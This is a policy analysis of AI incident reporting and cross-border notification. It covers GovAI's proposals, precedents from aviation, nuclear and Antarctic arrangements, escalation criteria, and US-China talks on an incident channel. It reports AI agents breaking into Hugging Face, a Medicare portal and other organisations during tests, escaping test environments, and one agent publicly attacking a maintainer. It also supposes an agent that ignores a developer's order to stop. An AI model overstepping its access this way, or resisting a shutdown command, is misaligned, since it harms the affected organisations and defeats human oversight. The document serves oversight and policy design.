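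The framework could thus record the facts that every authority needs, which would save work and make incidents comparable. But it can't determine whether a report is due, so if the visa forms case falls below every threshold, nobody has to fill in the common form. The framework also doesn't send anything abroad by itself; governments decide between themselves whether to warn each other.

### GovAI's proposals

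In a September 2026 analysis, GovAI notes that the public learned about these incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that agents had breached, and developers that chose to disclose them. Because several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, GovAI concludes that the laws have important gaps, both in bringing incidents to light and in ensuring that people learn from them.

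Its first two recommendations would extend the reporting duty to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which together would cover all three cases above. It would then no longer matter, at least for reporting, whether an escaped test model counts as a product on the market.

Other proposals concern evidence. GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve and to require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something. Hugging Face knew about its intruders four days before OpenAI recognised them as its own agents, and a reliable label on their traffic might have avoided that delay. A label would have helped less in Australia, whose systems hadn't detected the agent at all. OpenAI found that breach weeks later in preserved records, so the records mattered more there.

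GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack, but GovAI found that the limited scope of such voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered. Even EU law doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with each other. GovAI proposes that developers write a plan to fix each failure, that someone check they carry it out, and that the rest of the industry receive the lessons. If lessons aren't shared, OpenAI could repeat a fault that Anthropic had reported to the AI Office a month earlier.

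### Floods and silence

The Frontier Model Forum objects that a broad reporting duty would produce so many trivial reports that serious ones would be missed. This objection has some force when so many agents are running. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Suppose an authority received 20,000 reports a year. Sorting them at 15 minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time employees. Investigating each one for two working weeks would take 1.6 million hours, or more than 900 employees. An authority could therefore handle this many reports if most were short and it investigated very few, but not if the law required a full inquiry into each one.

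*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), an older American proposal, called for Congress to set up a voluntary and confidential reporting hub, probably at NIST because it doesn't enforce rules against companies. The forms would accept a lot of information but require very little. Contributors could get earlier or fuller access to other people's reports, and those who refused to share theirs would lose it. The hub would cost an estimated $10–25 million a year. The access rule is a sensible addition to any reporting system because it gives developers something to lose by staying silent.

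Under-reporting may be the more serious worry. FDD (2026), an American think tank, warned that companies would hesitate to share newly discovered vulnerabilities and details of their models' behaviour if doing so created liability, antitrust problems or damage to their reputation. The warning was about Gold Eagle, a clearing house for software flaws where sharing is voluntary. Companies can't opt out of a mandatory rule, but they can have lawyers draft every sentence, report the minimum and leave the cause "under investigation" for months.

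A company can also avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its evaluation runs and found three in which its models had broken into outside organisations. A less careful company would not have done the review and would have found none. If the legal deadline for reporting starts at discovery, a careful company faces deadlines, bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits that a careless one avoids. Widening the definition of a reportable incident gives companies more reason not to look, because every search then turns up more to report.

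GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours for candid, early reports. The protection should probably cover the report and not the incident, so that an injured person could still sue using other evidence. Otherwise a developer could escape responsibility for a disaster by reporting it first. China's rules reserve leniency for operators that took reasonable precautions and reported on time. A safe harbour could also require such precautions, so that a developer that kept no usable logs, for example, would get no protection.

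A safe harbour makes it less risky for developers to admit what they find, but it doesn't make them search. To make them search, the law would have to require them to review their agents' records at fixed intervals and keep proof of each review. Suppose the law had required a review within two weeks of each run and a short notice to the affected organisation within 72 hours of any unauthorised access. If the review had caught the Medicare break-in, Australia would have heard by about 6 July, nine weeks before the email arrived. Even a three-line notice that didn't explain why the agent did it would have let the agency start searching its logs that afternoon.

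## Which designs have kept rivals sharing in other fields?

Most proposals for AI incident reporting borrow from systems that aviation authorities, nuclear operators and governments have run for decades, some of which included both sides in the Cold War. The history of these systems helps to show which designs are worth copying. But even a system that has lasted fifty years did not necessarily cause its participants to cooperate, because they may have wanted to anyway.

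### Nine industries and seven design choices

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It breaks each system down into seven design choices. Here is how those choices apply to American aviation's best-known voluntary system and to California's law on frontier models.

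| Design choice | Aviation Safety Reporting System | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (learning or accountability) | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and others, to NASA | Developers, to the state's emergency office |
| Type of incident (safety, rights or security) | Safety | Safety and security |
| How far the danger has developed | Hazards and near misses | Mostly actual harm |
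| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, and NASA later deletes the name | Confidential |
| What follows a report | Alerts, research and a public database | Sharing within government and an annual summary |

A reporting system's goal often determines the rest of its design. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine don't volunteer information. A government that wants both may need two systems. Learning also depends on reports of near misses. In one hospital study Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 percent did major harm, so a system that accepted only serious cases would have missed nearly all of them.

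Some of the review's best figures concern mandatory reporting. Laws that made companies report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1 percent on average. Some of these laws exempted encrypted data, and companies then did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. Legal duties can evidently change how companies behave, but companies also exploit careless wording.

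The study is weaker evidence on what makes rivals share. Wei and Heim explain in the fuller version, published in 2025, that they started with 22 industries and kept those whose systems were public, well documented, open to at least two kinds of reporter, and not mainly meant for emergencies. This was a sensible way to collect design options, but it favours industries where reporting already works, and it removed finance, defence and telecommunications, where secrecy may matter more. Wei and Heim also largely left out exchanges between companies and did not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits. Their review is therefore more useful to governments that want to collect reports than to competitors that want to exchange them.

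### Aviation reports that go to NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines' pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

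The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can punish them, opened a reporting scheme in 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that a different agency had to receive the reports, and proposed NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA took over in April 1976, and the new Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) soon averaged about 400 reports a month. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million.

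NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the agency handles aviation safety reports. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter for details. NASA then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing, and destroys the original. It adds selected reports to a public database without identifying details. If a report describes a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can correct it. After one such alert in 2023, the FAA confirmed that two of its charts disagreed about the direction of a holding pattern, and arranged to correct them.

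In return for reporting, pilots get limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot meets these conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
- the pilot filed the report within 10 days

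The 10 days begin when the pilot knew or should have known of the violation, so pilots gain nothing by not looking, unlike under most deadlines for AI incidents. A separate regulation bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes (NASA, 2016).

The rise from no reports to 400 a month is the best evidence in the five cases that changing the design changed behaviour. But it doesn't show how much of the rise came from NASA's neutrality, because the FAA's deputy administrator also insisted on strong immunity.

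NASA's confidential reporting system for American railways, modelled on ASRS, suggests that a neutral recipient is not enough to keep rivals sharing. According to Wei and Heim, only 23 of about 800 companies took part, and some withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. A railway has to join before its workers can use the system, but ASRS avoids much of the rivalry between airlines because individuals, such as pilots, can file reports without asking their employer.

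NASA's reporting program also depends on others to act, because it has no power to enforce its alerts. In February 2026, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. Funding has been a problem too. InvestigateWest once reported that NASA fully processed only 20 percent of reports and that the program's funding had been flat since 1997.

The collision of an army helicopter and an airliner over the Potomac River in January 2025, which killed 67 people, shows what can happen when nobody acts on safety data. Since 2021, aircraft near Reagan National Airport had come too close to each other more than 15,200 times, including 85 especially close calls, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*. Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate airlines. Her testimony to Congress,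 *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), lists a lack of proactive data sharing and analysis among the safety issues. The warning signs were spread across several databases, so the failure was not specific to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA says nobody can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented.

### Nuclear operators that review each other

The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant damaged the nuclear industry far beyond the Soviet Union. In May 1989, six months before the Berlin Wall fell, operators from 31 countries met in Moscow to sign the charter of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989). They wanted to exchange information faster, build a shared database and put the staff of different plants in direct contact. WANO's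 more than 125 members now run more than 460 reactors, according to its *Our history*.

The main tool of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is the peer review. A team from other operators visits a plant, watches people at work and tells the management where practice falls short. WANO doesn't publish the findings, and World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows* stresses that the visits depend on discretion and trust. WANO also divides its work among regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, with a coordinating centre in London, so no single country hosts the whole organisation, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*.

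By 2003, WANO had reached its 200th peer review, at the South Ukraine plant (WANO, 2003). Operators on both sides of the former Cold War divide were letting foreign colleagues inspect their work. It is less clear that WANO's design persuaded them, because they had a lot to gain from sharing and little to lose even before WANO had a charter. The founders believed that an accident at one plant affected every plant, and after Chernobyl they had good reason to. Italy, for example, voted against nuclear power in 1987 and then closed its reactors. Most operators also sell electricity in separate national or regional markets, so a French company that helps a Japanese one loses few customers.

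The reviews have also failed to prevent a disaster. Tokyo Electric Power Company belonged to WANO when a tsunami flooded its Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011 and three reactors melted down. WANO then extended its reviews to emergency planning, severe accidents and plant design, and made them more frequent. Because the reviews are confidential, outsiders still can't easily tell whether an operator has followed the advice. The American operators' own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has more leverage because the industry's mutual insurer considers its ratings when setting premiums. Insurers could also use confidential reviews to set AI developers' premiums.

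### Notification after Chernobyl

The Soviet government announced the Chernobyl accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout, two days after the explosion. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It entered into force in October 1986 and now has more than 120 parties.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and affect safety in another country. The government concerned must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, directly or through the agency, the countries that may be affected. It must report the time, place and nature of the accident "forthwith", then share any information that would help others limit the damage. Each party names a contact point that is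 available at all hours. The convention sets no fine for failing to notify. Governments may report accidents with nuclear weapons, but the convention does not require them to.

The IAEA collects technical lessons separately. As Wei and Heim note, it has one incident system each for power plants, research reactors and facilities that make or process nuclear fuel. Engineers could already exchange lessons through the power-plant system in 1985, a year before Chernobyl, but this evidently didn't ensure that a government would promptly admit to an emergency.

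There is little evidence that the convention ensures governments report nuclear accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so governments have seldom had to choose between reporting one and hiding it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that appeared to come from the southern Urals. The IAEA asked governments for information, but none admitted to a release, and Russia denied that its nearby nuclear complex was responsible. Because the levels over Europe were harmless, a government could have argued that the duty to notify didn't apply. Developers can make the same argument about an AI agent that breaks into a computer and does no serious damage.

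A government that reports a nuclear accident promptly may do so mainly because it couldn't hide the accident for long, rather than because of the convention. Fallout crosses borders, so other countries would probably detect a large release within days. The convention still saves time, even for a government that would have reported anyway, by giving it a known contact and a list of what to report.

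### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions. It can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. Even so, most of its planned monitoring network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries is already running. The network records tremors in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases.

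The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which analyses it and gives every signatory access to the data and the analysis. Each government decides for itself whether someone has tested a bomb, and the centre doesn't accuse anyone. A country can therefore host a station or help pay for the network without agreeing to accept a verdict against itself.

The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. When Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty in 2023, it said it would keep its stations running. This is good evidence that states can exchange technical data while they disagree about the treaty it was meant for. But taking part requires little of them. A seismometer in Russia picks up earthquakes and explosions in many other countries, so hosting one is less self-incriminating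 than filing an incident report. The data also help with tsunami warnings, which gives coastal states another reason to support the network. And the largest powers have their own sensors, so a government would not escape detection by leaving.

Countries share monitoring data most readily when the data can't harm them. In August 2019, an explosion during a Russian weapons test killed several people and released radiation. Within days, several of Russia's radiation-monitoring stations stopped sending data to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring organization in Vienna. Russian officials said that sending it was voluntary. Other stations still recorded the explosion because the network was designed with overlapping coverage. But they could not fully replace air samples taken close to the site, and on-site inspections aren't available until the treaty enters into force.

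### Disputed claims in Antarctica

By the 1950s, seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims and reserved the right to make their own. In 1959, these nine countries and three others signed the Antarctic Treaty, which keeps the continent for peaceful purposes and requires them to exchange scientific plans, staff and results as far as practicable.

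Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty sets territorial claims aside without settling them. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken anyone's claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. A British scientist can therefore work at an Argentine station without conceding that Argentina owns the land. Under Article VII, each country with a vote in the treaty's meetings can send observers into any other country's station at any time. American observers inspected Soviet stations in the 1960s, when neither country would have allowed such inspections at its missile bases.

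The twelve countries that signed the treaty had already cooperated on research in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme of 1957 and 1958. They did so under an informal understanding that their work would not affect territorial claims. They needed this assurance before they had a treaty and then made it a central part of the text, in Article IV, which suggests that the article solved a real problem.

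Argentina and Britain stayed in the Antarctic Treaty when they fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982. The treaty's design probably deserves only part of the credit, since Antarctica is remote, expensive to occupy and hard to make money from. Inspections are also costly, and some stations go many years without one. The right to inspect may still deter violations, but nobody knows how many countries would have built something forbidden without it.

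### How well the features suit AI

These arrangements share several features, but AI differs in ways that matter for each of them. A report can reveal commercial secrets, the systems change from month to month, and competitors gain from learning what a rival's model can do.

| Feature | Where it appears | How far it carries over to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Learning kept apart from punishment | ASRS, WANO | Well for near misses, less so when outsiders are harmed |
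| A neutral recipient | ASRS, the test-ban network, the IAEA's systems | Partly, because there are few developers and few bodies that rivals all trust |
| A narrow scope | All five | Well, if the rules define events and not types of model |
| Regular meetings | WANO, the Antarctic Treaty | Partly, because they are too slow on their own |
| Reciprocity | WANO, Antarctic inspections | Partly, because visits expose secrets |
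| No prejudice to disputed claims | The Antarctic Treaty | Well between governments, but it can't bind victims |
| Independent detection | The notification convention, the test-ban network | Poorly at present |

An AI reporting system modeled closely on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) would give limited immunity. It would protect a developer that reported an agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment. If the agent got out and damaged another company's systems, the developer would have to report it under a mandatory system, as airlines must after certain accidents. This would reduce the legal risk of reporting near misses but not the competitive risk. Unlike a pilot who admits to misreading a chart, a developer that explains how its agent escaped might give competitors valuable information.

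Individual employees could report failures that their company is reluctant to disclose. Engineers often know about such failures, but a confidentiality agreement may prevent them from telling anyone. Pilots have had unions to negotiate for them, and Wei and Heim point out that some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes rely on unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

A neutral clearing house can remove names from reports before sharing them, but this works much better in aviation than it would in AI. Pilots of airliners and air taxis filed 4,695 reports in February 2026, so deleting a name makes the author hard to identify. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement has only six members. A company that received an unnamed report would have just five possible authors to consider, and the technical details might point to one. The clearing house would have to remove more of the detail or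 wait until several developers had reported something similar.

The recipient also needs staff who understand the reports. ASRS employs experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) observes that the public AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI failures from many industries, lacks the investigators that aviation has. Many of the people best qualified to investigate an escaped agent work for the developers. The recipient could recruit them and bar them from returning to a developer for a time, but it would have to pay well. A neutral recipient is even harder to find when governments are the ones sharing. NIST might fill that role for American developers, as NASA does for pilots, but China would hardly regard any American agency as neutral.

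A general-purpose model can fail in thousands of ways, so a duty to share every problem would be unmanageable. Rivals could start with a narrow scope, sharing only one kind of event, such as an agent entering a computer system without permission. That definition would still apply after a developer replaced its model, and it would separate the shared danger from the models' commercial features. But a narrow definition leaves gaps, as the ruthenium case suggests, so the parties should agree in advance on how to add new kinds of events.

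Lessons should also remain useful after the model is retired. A report that an agent escaped through a faulty proxy server can help other developers check their own proxies for years, whereas a detailed account of one model's odd behaviour may be useless to them once that model is gone.

Regular meetings lead each party to expect another round, so each has more to lose by withholding. Meetings alone can't keep up with AI, though. If reviewers visited a developer every four years, a company releasing a model every two months would release 24 between visits. The reviewers could assess how the company tests models and handles incidents, while urgent warnings went through a permanent channel like the alerts from the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Governments also sometimes cancel meetings in protest, as China has done with talks under its maritime safety agreement with the United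 States.

WANO's reviews are reciprocal. Reviewers know that colleagues from elsewhere will one day review their own plants, which should encourage them to be frank and fair. AI developers compete much more closely than plant operators do. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks at Anthropic would learn about its models and plans even without seeing any code. The two companies tested each other's models in 2025, but the tests were limited because neither company saw inside the other's systems. A shared outside auditor, as in the medical-device programme, could look more closely.

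Sharing doesn't always require reciprocity. Anyone can read the public database of the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), including airlines whose pilots have never filed a report. This is possible because the government funds the system and reporters lose almost nothing when others learn from their reports. AI developers will want more in return for reports that reveal more about their models' capabilities.

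The part of the Antarctic Treaty's Article IV that protects each country's position on disputed territorial claims would be easy to copy. An AI agreement could provide that reporting an incident isn't an admission of fault, and that accepting a report doesn't mean accepting the sender's account of the cause. The United States and China could then exchange warnings without either giving up its position on chip exports or on the copying of American models. The clause could not stop an injured company in a third country from suing, because that company would not be a party to the agreement. The part of Article IV that bans new claims would be harder to copy, because it was agreed when nobody expected much profit from Antarctica soon, while AI developers expect large profits from moving ahead.

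**Independent detection.** Nuclear explosions and large releases of radiation leave traces that foreign governments can measure, so a government that stays silent about one risks being found out. An AI agent that escapes inside a developer's own network may leave no trace outside it, and the Medicare portal's systems missed even an agent that broke in. Because AI has no equivalent of a foreign seismometer, an arrangement would have to rely on independent auditors with access to the developers' logs. An auditor would need a developer's cooperation, or a legal order, for nearly everything, while the test-ban network needs a country's permission only to put a station on its territory.

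## How would one government warn another, and can the United States and China do it?

Few AI incidents leave traces that a foreign government could detect on its own, so a government will often learn of an incident abroad only if another government reports it. But officials would soon stop reading the notices if they received one every time an AI agent overstepped its limits. Governments therefore need a threshold for deciding which incidents to escalate. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes one with eight criteria.

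### Eight criteria for involving other governments

Gomez and colleagues started with 27 possible considerations, such as how severe the harm was, whether anyone intended it, and how new the problem was. They took these from AI laws, databases of AI incidents, and the rules of other fields, including the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks and the EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms. They kept a consideration if it affected the decision to involve other governments, existing frameworks already used something like it, and officials could judge it with the little information they would have at the time. Nine passed, and two of these were combined into one criterion. They merged nine more into the others and dropped the remaining nine.

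Officials go through the criteria in order and reach one of three results. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

An incident can reach "escalate" if it has caused level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic) harm and spreads across borders. But officials should escalate at once, without waiting for harm, if a model has helped someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if a model's weights have leaked, or if a developer has lost control of a model. The precedent is the WHO's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues think such a trigger is justified when there is little time to act, inaction is likely to lead to severe and irreversible harm, and no single party can see both the cause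 and the harm. Most reporting duties in the EU and California apply only after harm has happened.

Intent was one of the considerations they dropped. Officials can rarely tell in the first hours whether someone meant to cause an incident. The WHO's rules likewise apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Leaving out intent is especially useful between rivals, because a government most needs to hear about an accident when it suspects an attack.

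### An agent in a foreign hospital

Suppose a developer is testing an agent that compares the prices of medical supplies. The agent gets into the network of a hospital in another country and locks the staff out of patient records for 30 hours. The hospital cancels 40 operations and sends ambulances elsewhere, but nobody dies, and the staff restore everything from a backup.

| Criterion | What officials have to decide | The invented case |
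|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did an AI system help cause the incident, and how certain is this? | Yes, once the developer matches its logs to the break-in |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military? | No |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did it involve help with weapons, leaked weights or loss of control? | Arguable; assume the agent stopped when told to |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a cause with other recent incidents? | None that anyone knows of |
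| 5. Harm | Is this a recognised kind of harm, and is it at level 4 or 5? | Recognised, but probably level 3 |
| 6. Spread across borders | Does containing it require other countries' help? | Yes; the agent runs in one country and did its damage in another |
| 7. Irreversible harm abroad | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | No |
| 8. Near miss | Did it reveal a weakness that threatens other systems or countries? | Yes, if other hospitals use the same software |

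The result is an alert, so the developer's government should tell the hospital's government what it knows and offer to help. Slightly different facts would lead to escalation. If a patient had died because of a cancelled operation, the harm would probably reach level 4. If the same fault had let agents into hospitals in ten countries, officials would treat the ten break-ins as one incident and judge the combined harm. And if the agent had kept going after the developer tried to stop it, officials would escalate immediately.

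The result also depends on when officials apply the criteria. For the first few hours, the hospital sees only an unknown intruder. Its government can't show that an AI system was involved, so the incident doesn't meet the first criterion. The developer has logs that would show whether one was, but it may not have read them. Gomez and colleagues use the term "detection asymmetry" for this problem, in which developers are usually the first who could see a hazard and have the least incentive to report it.

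Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten documented incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". These results depended heavily on judgment, and another team could reasonably have classified three of the incidents differently. In one, an AI coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. This got only an alert, even though nobody identified the agent's operator, so it is hard to see who was in control. The other two, which concerned sexualised deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots, were escalated even though neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm.

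Measurable thresholds would leave less room for disagreement. The EU's rules for financial firms include several, such as an outage of more than 24 hours or one that affects at least two member states. Two governments could agree that any AI incident that shuts down a hospital for a day requires a warning, even if they disagree about other aspects of the incident.

The scope criterion is a bigger problem for military rivals. Gomez and colleagues don't propose excluding military incidents, but they defer to existing rules that do, so they discarded a case about AI systems that select targets. The criteria could also exclude a malfunction of an American or Chinese military AI system near the other country's forces.

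### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The United States had tightened its controls on chip exports seven months earlier. The official who led the Chinese delegation was responsible for relations with North America, not for technology, which probably didn't help the discussion of technical risks. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Joe Biden was president.

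That November, Biden and Xi Jinping did agree that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was probably easier than agreeing on how to handle incidents. Neither government had to reveal anything about its systems or change anything it admitted to doing, and neither got a way to check on the other.

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would set up a dialogue on AI. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks on a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state groups, according to Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. The first session took place about four months later, in New York. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it as part of their trade talks, according to the Chinese state broadcaster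 CCTV News.

On 20 September, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI safety problems, and that their leaders would consider it at their coming summit (Caixin's *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制* (2026)). The next day, he told CNBC that the two sides had already agreed on an "incident line", according to iFeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026).

Trump and Xi ended their Washington summit on 25 September without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*). Each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed, and both accounts included a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"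 dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also said the leaders had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese account referred to the "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The Straits Times.

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the plan in a speech on 10 November, at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that they were setting up a direct channel so either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident (Sputnik, the Russian state news agency). He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Network's members had started with testing methods too.

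Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". This goes well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024 but is much vaguer. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement didn't appear in any written statement. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry said that AI should remain under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems. It is unclear whether a commander could approve a whole operation in advance or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

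The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November. No public report of the session seems to have appeared by early December, so it is unclear whether it took place. The session mattered because the negotiators had left the details for it. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that a person close to the Chinese side said there had been too little time in September to discuss specifics.

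### What nobody outside the talks knows

In mid-November, the United States and China still hadn't said when a warning would be required, who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| What is the channel for? | Prompt warnings about serious AI incidents |
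| Which incidents are serious enough? | None |
| Who answers at each end? | None, though Bessent and He lead the wider dialogue |
| How soon must a warning go out? | Promptly, with no deadline |
| What must the recipient do? | None |
| What if a government stays silent? | None |

The Chinese and American sides may want different things. Yuyuan Tantian expected the November session to cover what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report and how soon, and what should happen to a side that doesn't report them. Most American proposals are for a voluntary channel, with no penalty for not reporting. Yuyuan Tantian also wanted more countries to have a say in how AI is governed, whereas Elmgren and Koh want to limit the channel to two members so it is easier to run and has fewer political agendas to accommodate.

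Bessent spoke of warnings about incidents involving a country's own models. In the hospital case, the developer's government could not send such a warning until it recognised the agent. The hospital's government might notice the break-in days earlier, so it should be able to use the channel to ask whose agent was responsible.

### Unanswered hotlines and the maritime talks

The two governments already have emergency lines, but these have often failed in a crisis. Elmgren and Koh recall that calls on the hotline between Beijing and Washington went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. The two defence ministries have a separate line, but setting up a call requires 48 hours' notice, and the hospital in the invented case would have been back to normal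 before then. China also left this line unused in 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and again in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States.

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, signed in 1998, created regular meetings, rather than an emergency line, for the two armed forces to discuss how to avoid accidents between their ships and aircraft. China suspended the meetings in August 2022 because of Pelosi's visit. They resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since then, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. In November 2026, officers met in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. They reviewed how well both sides were following a code of conduct for unplanned encounters at sea and set the agenda for 2027.

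It is hard to tell how many accidents these talks have prevented. The Hainan collision happened three years after the agreement, and China then held the American crew for 11 days. In October 2023, the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. China had suspended the talks for about half of those two years, so the figure doesn't show whether the talks work when they take place.

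The agreement's main achievement may be that the talks restarted. The two sides still had a text, a format and a list of participants in 2024, so they didn't have to negotiate a new arrangement while relations were poor. Negotiating one can take a long time even when relations are better. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, Beijing announced that the two militaries were working on a memorandum about preventing accidents. Progress has been slow because American officials disagree among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

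### A standing dialogue on AI incidents

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has proposed an AI version of the maritime talks. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue that the two countries can keep such talks going if they meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and both get something useful from attending. Their dialogue would have four jobs:

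- agreeing on definitions of AI risks and incidents
- routinely exchanging information about risks, incidents and domestic rules
- setting procedures for notifying each other
- reviewing incidents together afterwards

A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, some of them from the military. Existing defence channels would deal with military AI in the physical world, such as an autonomous vessel that strays too close to a foreign warship.

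The notification channel that Elmgren and Koh describe would carry technical facts about incidents that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. Slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse, would not qualify. Officials on both sides would also use the channel for routine exchanges, so that they knew each other and the procedures before an emergency. During an emergency, it would be hard to develop what Kelly and colleagues call in their title "a habit of talking".

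Elmgren and Koh would have civilian agencies run the channel, because they think military bodies are more likely to break off contact in a political dispute. The US State Department could lead for the American side, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, now CAISSI), the American AI safety institute. The State Department already runs the American end of a similar centre for nuclear notifications, and the institute knows the developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI models before release. Officials on both sides could then consult AI experts. The dialogue is currently led by the Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier, who are both mainly responsible for economic matters.

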